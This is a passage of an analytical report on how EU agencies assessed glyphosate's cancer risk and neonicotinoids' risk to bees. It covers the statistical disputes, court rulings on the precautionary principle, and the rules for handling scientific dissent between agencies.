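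A trend test uses all four groups and accounts for the size of the doses. In the re-reading, five of the 198 males had tumours. Their feed contained an average of 19,000 parts per million of glyphosate, compared with about 9,100 for all the males. IARC used the Cochran–Armitage test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. The p-value was 0.034, which is statistically significant.

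The evidence for a trend is weaker than it appears from the p-value of 0.034, which comes from a one-sided test that tests only for an increase in tumours. A two-sided test, which allows for a change in either direction, gives about 0.07. The standard formula is also only approximate when there are so few tumours, and an exact one-sided calculation gives about 0.065. The result depends heavily on a single extra tumour in a control mouse. The first reading, which did not include that tumour, had a stronger trend, with a p-value of 0.016 that matches a two-sided test.

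The pairwise test can easily miss a rare tumour. If none of the 49 controls had tumours, five of the 50 high-dose mice would need them for a one-sided test to reach significance. Portier and colleagues made this point in general terms and preferred trend tests for rare tumours. IARC also cited a survey in which only one of 725 male CD-1 mice had a kidney tumour, which makes three in 50 look unusual.

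In its *Specific responses to the open letter sent by Prof. Christopher Portier*, EFSA concluded that the mouse tumours were most likely a chance finding. The researchers had planned pairwise comparisons, and EFSA thought assessors should not change the statistical method after seeing the results. More of the high-dose males had also lived to the end of the study, and older mice have had more time to develop tumours. Pathologists had found none of the early tissue changes that usually precede such tumours.

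EFSA's biological arguments seem stronger than its statistical one. In a later joint reply to Portier, de Seze and de Bruijn, officials at EFSA and ECHA, acknowledged that the international guidance recommends neither test over the other and describes the trend test as more powerful. RAC considered both kinds of test result and still reached EFSA's conclusion, so the choice of test cannot have been decisive.

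According to Paskalev's *The Clash of Scientific Assessors* (2020), the EPA first read the study as showing some carcinogenic effect at high exposure and classified glyphosate as a possible human carcinogen. After exchanges with Monsanto, the leading producer, the agency withdrew that classification but wanted the study repeated. Monsanto refused, and by 1991 the EPA had dropped the request.

### High doses and inconsistent results

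EFSA put the most weight on comparing the 1983 study with later ones. It considered four mouse studies valid, all using CD-1 mice. Tarazona and colleagues published the number of kidney tumours in males at each daily dose, measured in milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

| Study | Controls | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1 of 49 | 0 of 49 (157) | 1 of 50 (814) | 3 of 50 (4,841) |
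| 1993 | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 (100) | 0 of 50 (300) | 0 of 50 (1,000) |
| 1997 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 (165) | 0 of 50 (838) | 2 of 50 (4,348) |
| 2009 | 0 of 51 | 0 of 51 (71) | 0 of 51 (234) | 0 of 51 (810) |

There is no sign of an effect at doses up to 1,000 milligrams, but there may be one above 4,000. In the two studies that tested doses that high, five of the 100 high-dose males had tumours, compared with one of the 99 controls. Adding the two studies together is crude, and even then the difference is not significant in a pairwise test (p is about 0.11), but the excess is at the highest doses, where a real effect would be expected.

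EFSA argued that the high doses could explain the tumours in mice. International guidance recommends a top dose of 1,000 milligrams because larger amounts of any substance can injure tissue so badly that tumours develop as the tissue repairs itself. Some high-dose mice had lost weight or had changes in the liver and bladder. Portier and colleagues replied that a dose is excessive when it kills or seriously poisons animals, not when it slightly reduces their weight, and that no study had reported tumours arising through tissue repair.

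When tumours appear only at excessively toxic doses, ECHA's guidance allows assessors either to classify a substance in category 2 or not to classify it. As with titanium dioxide, the assessors had to decide whether an effect that appears only under extreme exposure is a property of the substance.

The argument about high doses does not apply to every tumour. In the 1993 study, four of 50 male mice on 1,000 milligrams a day had haemangiosarcomas and no other males did. The trend was highly significant, and the assessors had seen no clear sign of toxicity at that dose. EFSA instead compared the result with historical controls, untreated mice from earlier experiments, and found that four cases in 50 was within the range the same laboratory had seen before. Portier and colleagues said the only historical data they could find in BfR's addendum came from the wrong period or the wrong strain for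 most of the studies. EFSA replied that it had accepted historical data only from the laboratory that did the study.

The 2009 study may be the most awkward for EFSA. Each dose group had 51 males, and the number with lymphoma rose from none in the controls to one, two and then five at the top dose of 810 milligrams, again with no sign of toxicity. There were no reliable historical controls. EFSA called the difference between the top-dose group and the controls non-significant, which is correct for a two-sided test (p about 0.056) but not for a one-sided test (p about 0.028). In EFSA's favour, lymphoma is common in these mice. Two of 50 controls had it in the 1997 study and four of 50 in the 1993 study, so the absence of lymphoma in the 2009 controls may have been due to chance.

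Assessors who test dozens of tumour types in several studies should also expect some significant results by chance, about one in 20 tests if there is no effect. ECHA counted 11 significant increases in seven studies. Whether chance could explain all 11 depends on how many tests the assessors ran and how independent the tests were, and the two sides did not agree on how to work that out. In a 2020 re-analysis, Portier concluded that glyphosate causes several kinds of tumour in rodents.

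Much of the disagreement was about how to weigh positive studies against negative ones, and had little to do with statistics. Under IARC's criteria, and under one definition in EU law, a causal increase in malignant tumours in two independent studies of one species is "sufficient" evidence. The Austrian group Global 2000 argued that glyphosate therefore belonged in category 1B. ECHA answered that EU law also requires assessors to weigh all the evidence together, including negative results. IARC regarded two positive mouse studies as enough, whereas EFSA and RAC asked whether the positive results stood out from the full set of results.

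### Studies of people

Epidemiologists study glyphosate and cancer in two main ways. In a case-control study, they ask people with the disease and similar people without it about past exposure. In a cohort study, they record the exposure of a large group first and then track who falls ill. Case-control studies gather many cases of a rare disease quickly, but people who are ill may remember their exposure differently from people who are not. The table shows the main results for non-Hodgkin lymphoma. A ratio of 1 means no association, and an interval that includes 1 means the result is not statistically significant.

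| Study | Design | Size | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2001 | Case-control | 517 cases, 1,506 controls | 1.26 (0.87–1.80); 2.12 (1.20–3.73) for use on more than two days a year |
| Sweden, 2002 | Case-control, pooled | 515 cases, 1,141 controls | 3.04 (1.08–8.52); 1.85 (0.55–6.20) after adjustment |
| US Midwest, 2003 | Case-control, pooled | 650 cases, 1,933 controls | About 1.8 before adjustment |
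| US Agricultural Health Study, 2005 | Cohort | 54,315 people, 92 cases | 1.1 (0.7–1.9) |
| Sweden, 2008 | Case-control | 910 cases, 1,016 controls | 2.02 (1.10–3.71); 1.51 (0.77–2.94) after adjustment |
| France, 2009 | Case-control | 244 cases, 456 controls | 1.0 (0.5–2.2) |
| Agricultural Health Study, 2018 update | Cohort | 54,251 people | 0.87 (0.64–1.20) for the heaviest users |
| France, Norway and US, 2019 | Three cohorts, pooled | 316,270 people, 2,430 cases | 0.95 (0.77–1.18) |

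IARC and EFSA had the same human studies in 2015. IARC's group combined six of them, using the most fully adjusted results, and estimated a risk ratio of 1.3 (1.03–1.65), a small and barely significant increase. EFSA called the association "very limited", a label not found in the legal criteria. Portier and colleagues objected that BfR had looked for unequivocal evidence of a strong association. They argued that this is the test for "sufficient" evidence, and that evidence that fails it may still be "limited".

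EFSA's reply shows how much its view of the human studies depended on its view of the animal studies. The legal criteria require a judgement on whether a causal explanation is credible. IARC thought a causal link in people was credible because it had found tumours in animals and a plausible mechanism. EFSA did not, because it had found neither.

The two sides also disagreed about the Agricultural Health Study, which follows American farmers and other pesticide users. Portier and colleagues thought it too weak to outweigh the case-control studies because it had only 92 lymphoma cases, compared with 650 in the pooled Midwestern study, and its median follow-up of 6.7 years was probably too short for cancers to develop. EFSA pointed out that the number of patients who had used glyphosate matters more, and that there were 71 in the cohort and only 36 in the Midwestern study. EFSA was right about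 that comparison, but it did not answer the objection about follow-up.

In the 2018 update by Andreotti and colleagues, which had longer follow-up, even the heaviest users still had no higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma. IARC's working group had been unable to use these data because IARC's rules allowed only published results. Paskalev recounts allegations that the findings were already clear by 2013 and that the group's chair, Aaron Blair, who was also one of the cohort's researchers, did not mention them. IARC called the allegations misleading or false.

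The later evidence as a whole weakens the case for a link but does not eliminate it. Leon and colleagues, who pooled the three cohorts in 2019, found no association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma overall (hazard ratio 0.95) but a possible one with its most common subtype (1.36, 1.00–1.85). In a meta-analysis the same year, Zhang and colleagues combined the most heavily exposed groups from the cohort and case-control studies and estimated a relative risk of 1.41 (1.13–1.75). Whether to prefer 0.95 or 1.41 depends largely on how much one trusts case-control studies.

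### The letter of the 96 and the Swedish dissent

Within days of EFSA's announcement, Portier and 95 other scientists, including most of IARC's working group, wrote to the EU health commissioner, Vytenis Andriukaitis, urging the Commission to disregard EFSA's finding. Neslen (2016) reported in *EU scientists in row over safety of glyphosate weedkiller* that Andriukaitis found the divergence "disconcerting" but replied that EU law gave EFSA its role and that he could not simply set its conclusion aside.

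Bernhard Url, EFSA's director, complained to a parliamentary committee that the signatories had not seen the evidence and had left the domain of science by campaigning in public. He called it "the first sign of the Facebook age of science". His criticism was unfair, because the letter made detailed technical arguments, several of which EFSA later answered in its *Specific responses*. EFSA's fairest complaint was that the signatories had attacked its use of historical controls as if it had no other grounds, when it had also relied on inconsistent results, excessive doses and the absence of early tissue changes.

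One national expert had also disagreed with EFSA. The *Conclusion* records that the peer review experts agreed "with only one exception" but does not name the country. BakeryandSnacks' *Glyphosate is unlikely to cause cancer, says EFSA* (2015) identified the country as Sweden and quoted Sten Flodström, a toxicologist who advised the Swedish Chemicals Agency and saw "a lot of sense in the IARC conclusion". According to EFSA's reply to Portier, the dissenter considered the human evidence "limited" and thought it justified category 2. Although the dissenter sided with IARC, a category 2 classification would not have triggered the 2009 pesticide law's bar on carcinogens.

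### Paskalev's argument about the law

Paskalev argues that law shaped both assessments so thoroughly that nobody can separate the science from the law. IARC's rules exclude unpublished studies and direct its groups to consider a pesticide together with its commercial products. EU law requires companies to submit their own studies and directs EFSA to assess the active substance. Because people are exposed to products and never to pure glyphosate, EFSA's remit makes human studies harder to use, whatever their quality.

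Paskalev's second point is that the 2009 pesticide law gave opponents of glyphosate leverage that no other objection offered, because a cancer classification can end an approval by itself. In 2013 a report by the environmental group Friends of the Earth mentioned cancer only once, among concerns about wildlife, water and soil, and did not demand a complete ban. After IARC's verdict, the public argument was almost entirely about cancer. Paskalev calls this a proxy war, in which people who dislike industrial farming or Monsanto's market power have to argue about mouse tumours. Url said something similar, though he wanted to keep values out of scientific agencies, which Paskalev thinks is impossible.

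The proxy war explains well why the dispute became so bitter, but the legal argument explains less well why the verdicts differed. The Swedish expert worked under the same law and with the same studies as the others, yet reached a conclusion closer to IARC's. The EPA, under American law, reached one close to EFSA's. Paskalev partly anticipates this objection, since he insists that rules never remove judgement and uses the 1983 mice as his example. He also doubts the Commission's claim that EU law obliges EFSA to base its assessments mainly on company studies, and notes that the General Court annulled the approval of another herbicide, paraquat, partly because the Commission had ignored third-party studies.

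### The renewal of 2017

The Commission wanted RAC's opinion as well as EFSA's before deciding whether to renew glyphosate's approval, so it extended the approval, which was due to expire at the end of June 2016, by 18 months. RAC agreed with EFSA, which allowed the Commission to justify a renewal, but many governments still hesitated. The Commission eventually proposed renewing the approval for five years, although the law allows up to 15. In November 2017, 18 of the then 28 governments voted for this in the appeal committee, just enough for a qualified majority, and the Commission renewed the approval in December. Manufacturers must apply three years before an approval expires, so their next application was due by the end of 2019.

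## Neonicotinoids: deciding when key data are missing

The assessors of glyphosate had dozens of studies and disagreed about how to weigh them. When EFSA assessed three neonicotinoid insecticides in 2012, nobody had done the studies that might have settled how risky they were, and the Commission had to decide without those studies whether to restrict the products.

Neonicotinoids are insecticides chemically related to nicotine. They paralyze and kill insects by attacking the central nervous system, and are much less toxic to mammals. Plants absorb them and carry them into every leaf and flower, so a coating on the seed protects the crop for weeks without spraying. In a laboratory test, an oral dose of about four billionths of a gram of clothianidin per bee is enough to kill half the honeybees.

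### How bees meet the insecticide

Bees carry residues back to the hive in pollen and nectar from treated crops. Sowing machines can rub the coating off treated seeds and blow it out as dust. In spring 2008, dust from badly coated maize seed damaged more than 11,000 honeybee colonies in the Rhine valley in Germany. Bees may also drink guttation fluid, the drops of sap that some young plants release at their leaf tips.

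A neonicotinoid dose too small to kill a bee can still harm its colony. In March 2012 the journal *Science* published two studies of such effects. Henry and colleagues glued radio tags to honeybees and found that many fed thiamethoxam never returned to the hive. Whitehorn and colleagues found that bumblebee colonies exposed to imidacloprid grew more slowly and produced about 85 per cent fewer queens. EFSA thought the doses were probably higher than bees encounter in the field and called for more research.

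The Commission asked EFSA to reassess clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam by the end of 2012. EFSA had played no part in the original approval of clothianidin and thiamethoxam. In 2008, it reported that it had found, or could not exclude, a high risk to bees, birds and other animals from imidacloprid. The EU approved imidacloprid that year.

### The conclusions of January 2013

EFSA judged all three substances unacceptable for use on crops that attract honeybees, because of residues in pollen and nectar. The table shows where EFSA positively identified a high acute risk, meaning a high risk of death soon after exposure. Its source is *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union's judgment on the manufacturers' later challenge.

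| Route | Clothianidin | Imidacloprid | Thiamethoxam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust from sowing | Maize, cereals, oilseed rape | Maize, cereals, oilseed rape, cotton | Maize, cereals, cotton; oilseed rape except at the lower rate |
| Pollen and nectar | Oilseed rape | Oilseed rape, cotton, sunflowers | None identified |
| Guttation fluid | Assessment not finished | Assessment not finished | Maize |

For many other uses, EFSA reached no conclusion because it lacked the data to assess long-term effects on colony survival, the risk to bumblebees and solitary bees, and the residues left in the soil for the next crop. EFSA named each of these gaps in its conclusions, so readers could tell low-risk uses from uses that nobody had properly examined.

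The data gaps existed partly because the science had improved. In May 2012 EFSA's pesticides panel had published an opinion on assessing risks to bees that found weaknesses in the existing European testing scheme. The companies had produced most of their data before then and had not looked for the effects the panel now considered important.

Pesticide testing normally proceeds in three tiers. The first compares the expected exposure with the dose that harms bees in a laboratory. A substance that fails can go on to tests with colonies in tents or tunnels, and then to trials in open fields. EFSA had some studies from the later tiers but mostly had to rely on the first, which is deliberately cautious. The Commission later acknowledged in court that field trials might have ruled out some of the risks that EFSA could not.

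The Commission proposed a partial ban within weeks. In March 2013, 13 governments voted for it in the standing committee, nine voted against and five abstained. In the appeal committee in April, 15 voted for it, eight voted against and four abstained. Neither vote reached a qualified majority, so the Commission adopted the ban itself in May. It prohibited all three substances on about 100 crops that attract bees, including maize, oilseed rape and sunflowers, and on cereals sown from January to June. Farmers could still use them in greenhouses, on winter cereals and on sugar beet, which they harvest before it flowers.

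### How large a loss is acceptable?

To decide whether a pesticide harms bees too much, assessors need a protection goal, which specifies what to protect, where, over what period, and how much harm to tolerate. The choice involves a trade-off between bees and crop yields, so EFSA's panel left it to the Commission and the member states. A former head of EFSA's pesticides unit told a British parliamentary committee in 2013 that "What is safe?" was "not just a scientific question". In its conclusions, EFSA had often been unable to finish an assessment because nobody had set the criteria.

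In a guidance document published in July 2013, two months after the ban, EFSA proposed that a pesticide should not shrink a honeybee colony by more than 7 per cent, and that this should hold for at least 90 per cent of colonies at the edges of treated fields. The 7 per cent limit comes from expert judgement about how large a loss a colony can easily recover from. It has a large effect on how much evidence a company must produce.

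Suppose that colonies at different untreated fields vary in size, with a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the average. (The 15 per cent is an assumption for illustration.) A trial compares a group of treated fields with an equal group of untreated ones. It should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real loss of *d* per cent, and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The standard formula for the number of fields in each group is

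*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / *d*)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to those two chances. Honeybees fly several kilometres to feed, so the fields must also be far apart. The last column of the table allows each field a circle with a radius of two kilometres.

| Loss to detect | Fields per group | Fields in total | Land needed (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
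| 20% | 9 | 18 | 230 |
| 10% | 36 | 72 | 900 |
| 7% | 72 | 144 | 1,800 |
| 3.5% | 288 | 576 | 7,200 |

Halving the tolerated loss quadruples the required size of a trial. If the tolerated loss is 7 per cent, a trial of one product on one crop would need an area larger than Greater London.

Whether a small trial helps the company depends on who has the burden of proof. A trial with 18 fields is too small to show that the loss is below 7 per cent, so it is no use to a company that must prove this, however healthy the bees look. But if the regulator must prove that the loss is above 7 per cent, the same trial helps the company, because it will usually find nothing significant.

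EFSA's guidance could not formally apply until the member states endorsed it, and they never did. Several governments and the manufacturers thought the field trials were impractical. Industry analyses also concluded that most pesticides, including weedkillers with low toxicity to bees, would fail the first tier and so need such trials. Beekeepers and environmental groups replied that the old scheme ignored long-term exposure and wild bees. In 2019 the Commission tried to adopt only the parts on acute toxicity, which governments could accept, but the European Parliament rejected the plan as too weak.

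The Commission had by then asked EFSA to revise the document. This time the agriculture ministers chose the protection goal before the scientists finished the method. In June 2021 they settled on a maximum loss of 10 per cent for honeybee colonies, which on the assumptions above halves the number of fields a trial needs. EFSA published the revised guidance in May 2023. It sets no numerical limit for bumblebees and solitary bees, because there were too few data on how much loss their populations can stand. The guidance needed the member states' endorsement before it could apply.

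### Two large field trials

Rundlöf and colleagues published the most influential trial in 2015, in *Nature*. They paired 16 fields of spring oilseed rape in southern Sweden and sowed one field in each pair with seed coated with clothianidin and a second insecticide. They counted wild bees and placed honeybee colonies, bumblebee colonies and solitary bees beside every field.

The treated fields had about half as many wild bees as the untreated ones. Bumblebee colonies beside treated fields gained less weight and produced fewer queens. Solitary bees built brood cells at six of the eight untreated fields and at none of the treated ones. Honeybee colonies showed no significant difference. With eight fields in each group, though, the formula above gives a smallest detectable loss of 21 per cent, close to the researchers' own estimate of about a fifth. The trial was therefore strong evidence of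 harm to wild bees but gave little evidence on whether honeybees were safe by EFSA's standard of 7 per cent.

Manufacturers objected that most European farmers sow oilseed rape in autumn, which leaves less insecticide in the flowers the following spring, and that the coating also contained another insecticide. These points limit how far the size of the effect applies to other farms, but they don't explain the effect away.

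Woodcock and colleagues published a trial on winter oilseed rape in *Science* in 2017. They used 33 sites in Britain, Germany and Hungary. A third of the sites had seed coated with clothianidin, a third had thiamethoxam and a third had neither. Bayer and Syngenta, which make the insecticides, paid for most of the trial, and the British government's environmental research council paid for part of the work on wild bees.

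The results differed by country. In Hungary, honeybee colonies near fields treated with clothianidin had 24 per cent fewer workers the following spring. In Germany the researchers found no lasting harm, and some measures were better at treated sites during flowering. In Britain so many colonies died over the winter, at treated and untreated sites alike, that comparison was difficult. Among bumblebees and solitary bees, nests with more neonicotinoid residue produced fewer offspring. Some of that residue was imidacloprid, which was not used in the trial and presumably remained from earlier crops.

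Woodcock and colleagues concluded that neonicotinoids reduce bees' capacity to establish new populations. The companies found the same data reassuring, counting 258 measurements of which 238 showed no significant effect, nine showed a harmful one and seven a beneficial one. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about 13 significant results among 258, so 16 is unremarkable.

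That count is a fair reason not to single out the Hungarian figure. But it gives every measurement equal weight, and with 11 sites per treatment, most of the 238 tests could have detected only a large effect. The link between residues and reproduction in wild bees is harder to dismiss because it is based on the amount of insecticide in each nest, not just the treatment assigned to the field. It is still only an association, and something else that varies with residues, such as intensive farming nearby, could explain part of it.

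### The outdoor ban of 2018

In the 2013 regulation, the Commission promised to begin reviewing new evidence within two years. EFSA collected this evidence and published updated conclusions in February 2018, covering bumblebees and solitary bees as well as honeybees. It found that most outdoor uses posed a risk to at least one of the three types of bee. Some combinations of crop, bee and route of exposure were low-risk, but hardly any use was low-risk for every type of bee and every route. Because of residues in soil and in flowers at the edges of fields, a ban limited to crops attractive to bees would not be enough to protect them.

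EFSA used its 2013 guidance for this work, although the member states had not endorsed it. In April 2018, 16 governments representing about 76 per cent of the population voted to ban all outdoor use, four voted against and eight abstained. The member states thus accepted the method's results for three substances while declining to commit to it for all the others. The Commission adopted the ban in May, exempting only permanent greenhouses. The manufacturers later stopped seeking renewal, and the last of the three approvals, for imidacloprid, ended in December 2020.

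In 2013, Bayer and Syngenta sued the Commission over that year's ban, and Syngenta also sought at least 367.9 million euros in damages. The judges had to assess the ban on what the Commission knew at the time of the decision, so the 2018 evidence did not decide whether the ban had been lawful.

### Did precaution justify acting in 2013?

The Commission's case rests on five premises.

1. EU law allows a pesticide only if honeybees' exposure is negligible or it has no unacceptable effects on the survival and development of their colonies.
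2. By early 2013 there was good scientific reason to doubt that the three substances met this condition.
3. Nobody could fill the data gaps without several more years of work.
4. If the doubts were justified, continued use during those years would harm pollinators on which crops and wild plants depend.
5. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may take protective measures while such uncertainty persists, and protecting the environment outweighs economic interests.

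The companies mainly argued that EFSA had found only hypothetical risks; they did not dispute that bees matter. Earlier judgments, including *Pfizer*, bar authorities from acting on conjecture alone. After losing the case, Syngenta still maintained that the Commission had relied on "a hypothetical risk", according to AGDAILY's *Bayer, Syngenta disappointed by EU neonicotinoids court ruling*.

The General Court accepted that EFSA's conclusions might contain "false alarms", because EFSA had relied mostly on first-tier tests. But for some risks, EFSA had more than laboratory data. Syngenta argued that the guttation risk in maize was unrealistic because the plant attracts bees only when it flowers, weeks after the insecticide in its sap has declined. EFSA had four field studies on this risk, and three pointed to bee deaths just as the maize seedlings emerged.

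The companies also cited years of national monitoring that had shown no link between neonicotinoids and colony deaths. Bayer argued that the absence of a correlation proves the absence of a cause. The judges answered that monitoring has no untreated control group and cannot separate the effects of the insecticide from those of weather, disease and farming practice. It can reveal a risk but cannot rule one out. The statistics of field trials support the judges, since even a carefully controlled experiment with 18 fields would miss a loss of 10 per cent most of the time.

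A further objection was that EFSA's tests mostly measured deaths of individual bees, while the law protects colonies, which can replace some losses. Everyone agreed that heavy losses eventually endanger a colony. The Commission considered losses of up to 3.5 per cent negligible, Bayer pointed to the 7 per cent in EFSA's draft guidance, and Syngenta cited a study by its own employees that put the threshold for any effect on the colony above 20 per cent. The General Court held that the Commission could act before scientists settled the number.

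The premise was weakest for thiamethoxam. EFSA had identified no risk from its residues in pollen and nectar, yet the Commission banned it on crops attractive to bees. The Commission relied on the data gaps and on the guttation result for maize, the only crop with data. It extended that result to dozens of other crops, reasoning that they exude drops too. Syngenta replied that bees visit fields only during flowering. A beekeeping expert told the court that bees look for water early in the morning in all kinds of crops, and the judges accepted the ban.

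The companies had a real grievance on the third premise. They could not have filled the data gaps because, without finished guidance, they did not know which tests EFSA would accept. The Commission did not deny this. The General Court estimated that finishing the guidance and running the trials would have taken two and a half to four years, and held that the Commission could reasonably refuse to wait that long. Later events support this judgment, because governments never endorsed the 2013 guidance.

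### Who had to prove what

A company that wants a new approval must prove that its product is safe. When the Commission reviews an existing approval before it expires, the Commission bears the burden of proof. The General Court nevertheless set a modest standard. The Commission needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubt about the product's safety, even if that evidence does not resolve the uncertainty. It can meet this standard by showing that the law has become stricter and that the old studies were not designed to detect all the risks the law now covers.

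The Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Bayer's appeal in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), and in some respects went further than the lower court. It held that the precautionary principle does not require an exhaustive assessment, because the principle applies when the science is uncertain. The Commission need not postpone a measure because studies are under way, and a company's right to be heard does not include time to run new ones. Once the Commission has raised reasonable doubt with solid evidence, the company must again show that its substance meets the approval criteria.

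The Court of Justice also found that the Commission may open a review at any time, correcting the General Court's view that the Commission needs new scientific knowledge first. The correction did not affect the result. A Bayer spokesperson told the Insurance Journal (2021) that the verdict seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence.

The description is fairly accurate for opening a review, but not for restricting a substance, because the Commission must still produce solid evidence of a risk. The companies' better complaint is that whenever legislators tighten the criteria, old dossiers end up with gaps that the Commission can use against the product. The legislators knew this when they wrote the 2009 pesticide law, which applies its stricter rules on bees to substances already on the market. They evidently thought it was worse to leave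 a substance with untested risks in use than to penalise a company for not having done tests that nobody had asked for.

### What the courts required on costs

The Commission's 2000 communication on the precautionary principle calls for an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. The companies said the Commission had not carried one out. The General Court required no formal report or precise figures, and it accepted an internal note of January 2013 to the commissioner in charge, which summarised an industry-commissioned study of the economic losses.

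However, on the same day the court largely annulled similar restrictions on fipronil, another insecticide, because the Commission had imposed them without any prior impact assessment, according to the General Court's press release *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018).

The companies warned that farmers would switch to older insecticides sprayed in higher doses, which might harm bees more. The judges agreed that some switching was likely. But Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses for years without reporting harm to farming or the environment, and the court let the Commission treat the lack of reports as a sign that there had been little or no harm.

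This is hard to reconcile with the ruling on monitoring. Under the judgment, the absence of reported bee deaths did not show that neonicotinoids were safe, but the absence of reported problems did show that banning them was safe. Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, describe the judgment as taking "a precautionary approach to evidence", which fits. A defender can say that the law deliberately gives the environment the benefit of the doubt. But the warning about replacement sprays also concerned the environment, and nobody had investigated it very thoroughly.

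### Emergency authorisations

Governments could soften the bans under Article 53 of the 2009 law, which lets a member state authorise a product for up to 120 days if a pest threatens crops and no other reasonable means can control it. The General Court gave this exemption as one reason why the 2013 ban was proportionate.

Sugar beet growers relied on the emergency exemption after 2018, when they lost the coated seed that protected their plants from virus-carrying aphids. Some governments granted it year after year. The Commission asked EFSA to check 17 of these exemptions, which 11 countries had issued for sugar beet in 2020 and 2021. In November 2021 EFSA found that all 17 were justified, because alternatives were lacking or pests might become resistant to them.

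PAN Europe, a network of groups campaigning against pesticides, and a Belgian beekeeper challenged Belgium's authorisations of seed coated with clothianidin and thiamethoxam. In January 2023 the Court of Justice ruled (C-162/21) that Article 53 lets a government allow products that lack normal authorisation, but not treated seeds whose sale and use the EU has expressly banned. Within days France abandoned its plan for another year of coated beet seed. EFSA had assessed whether farmers had an alternative, but under the Court's reading a lack of alternatives could not justify the exemption.

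### Acetamiprid and the French laws

The ruling did not affect acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid that the EU has approved until 2033. It is more than a thousand times less toxic to honeybees than clothianidin when swallowed. France had nevertheless banned it along with the others from September 2018, as EUbusiness reported at the time.

The main question about acetamiprid is its effect on people. In May 2024 EFSA's pesticides panel reviewed evidence that it might disrupt brain development before and after birth. The panel found major uncertainties in the studies and asked for better ones. In the meantime it proposed cutting the acceptable daily intake from 0.025 to 0.005 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, applying an extra safety factor of five on top of the customary 100 to account for the missing data. EFSA identified 38 residue limits on foods that would have to fall, and the Commission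 and the member states lowered them in 2025.

French growers of hazelnuts and sugar beet complained that competitors elsewhere in the EU could still use acetamiprid. In July 2025 the National Assembly passed a law, named after the senator Laurent Duplomb, that would have allowed exemptions from the French ban. More than two million people signed a petition against it. In August the Constitutional Council struck out the exemption as contrary to the constitutional Charter for the Environment. The exemption had no time limit, was not restricted to particular crops, and allowed spraying as well as seed coatings.

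Parliament tried again with more conditions, and on 20 July 2026 the National Assembly adopted an emergency farming law that allows a conditional return of acetamiprid and flupyradifurone, a related insecticide (L'Internaute, *Ces insecticides finalement autorisés en France*, 2026). The environment minister tried to resign over the issue (Euronews, *French government in turmoil over pesticides*, 2026). The Constitutional Council upheld the law in August. The left-wing party La France insoumise then put forward a bill, for debate on 29 October, to repeal the reintroduction (LCP, the French parliamentary television channel, *Acétamipride*).

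The EU's outdoor ban on the other three substances still stood in late 2026. Since March 2026 the EU has also cut permitted residues of clothianidin and thiamethoxam in imported food to the lowest level laboratories can reliably measure, to protect pollinators outside Europe. The Commission, however, was proposing to raise the residue limits for acetamiprid in several foods, including honey and plums. The Parliament's environment committee opposed the proposal on 1 December 2026. PAN Europe's *Acetamiprid in food* (2026) describes the vote as a veto, but only the full Parliament can block the measure.

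## Dissent within committees and between agencies

In the neonicotinoid cases EFSA gave one answer, and its critics were mostly companies. In other cases, a committee member votes against the committee's opinion, or another public authority reaches a different conclusion about the same substance. EU law has a procedure for each situation. Scientists without an official role can comment when an agency consults the public, but the agency does not have to settle its differences with them. No procedure for settling differences applied to the letter on glyphosate from Portier and 95 colleagues.

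### When a committee member dissents

*Article 38 Transparency* (2002), a provision of the General Food Law Regulation, requires EFSA to publish its panels' opinions with "minority opinions always being included". CHMP also appends the dissenters' statement to its opinion. *Article 8 Evaluation procedure* (2020) requires EMA's committee for gene and cell therapies, which drafts opinions for CHMP, to state any divergent positions and their grounds in the draft.

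ECHA keeps dissent further apart from the committee's opinion. The opinion of its Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) contains only the majority's position and reasons. The minutes record that a member has submitted a minority position, which ECHA publishes separately. A 2025 working paper of the Council of the European Union on ECHA's new founding regulation contains a proposal to include minority positions and their grounds in the opinion. That would help, because officials who draft a law and judges who review it start from the opinion and can easily overlook a dissent published elsewhere.

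Milder doubts are harder to see. In autumn 2015 three members of EFSA's panel on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) abstained in votes on a maize and a soybean, according to AgroPages' *EFSA GMO Panel member warns of health risks from Syngenta GM maize* (2016), a critic's article on a trade site. EFSA's *Decision of the Management Board of the European Food Safety Authority*, which revised the panels' rules in 2017, requires experts who take part in adopting an opinion to declare themselves for or against it, which seems to rule out abstention.

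Jean-Michel Wal, an allergy specialist on the same panel, formally dissented in 2016. Syngenta wanted to sell maize that combined five genetic modifications. The panel cleared it, along with 20 combinations of fewer modifications. Syngenta had supplied no data on those 20, and the panel extrapolated from the single modifications and from combinations it had already assessed. Wal accepted the conclusion on the five together but rejected the extrapolation, warning of "uncontrolled risk" to some consumers. A second member reportedly intended to join him but then withdrew. Wal later complained that EFSA's published account of the meeting read like a prosecutor's rebuttal of his opinion.

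### Article 30 step by step

Article 30 of the General Food Law Regulation applies when EFSA and another body differ. Its older wording, which British legislation preserves as *Section 3 Operation* (2019), covered the disputes up to the end of 2025. It required EFSA to watch for possible divergence from bodies doing similar work, and to contact the other body early so that both had all the relevant information. If a substantive scientific divergence remained, the next step depended on which body was involved.

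The EU has since rewritten the article. The table compares the old duties with the text in force since 1 January 2026, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

| Other body | Until the end of 2025 | Since 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU agency or EU scientific committee | Both must resolve the divergence or send the Commission a joint document, which becomes public | The same, but the joint report must also give the reasons for the divergence, including differences in method |
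| National body of a member state | Both must resolve the divergence or publish a joint document | Both must cooperate and, if they cannot agree, publish a joint report with reasons |
| Outside body such as IARC | EFSA must make contact and share information | The text makes no exception for outside bodies |

In 2015, therefore, nothing obliged EFSA and IARC to explain jointly why they disagreed about glyphosate. Readers had to piece the reasons together from letters, replies and journal articles. The new wording appears to cover such a case, since it refers simply to "the other body". But an EU regulation cannot bind an agency of the World Health Organization, so IARC would still have to agree to a joint report.

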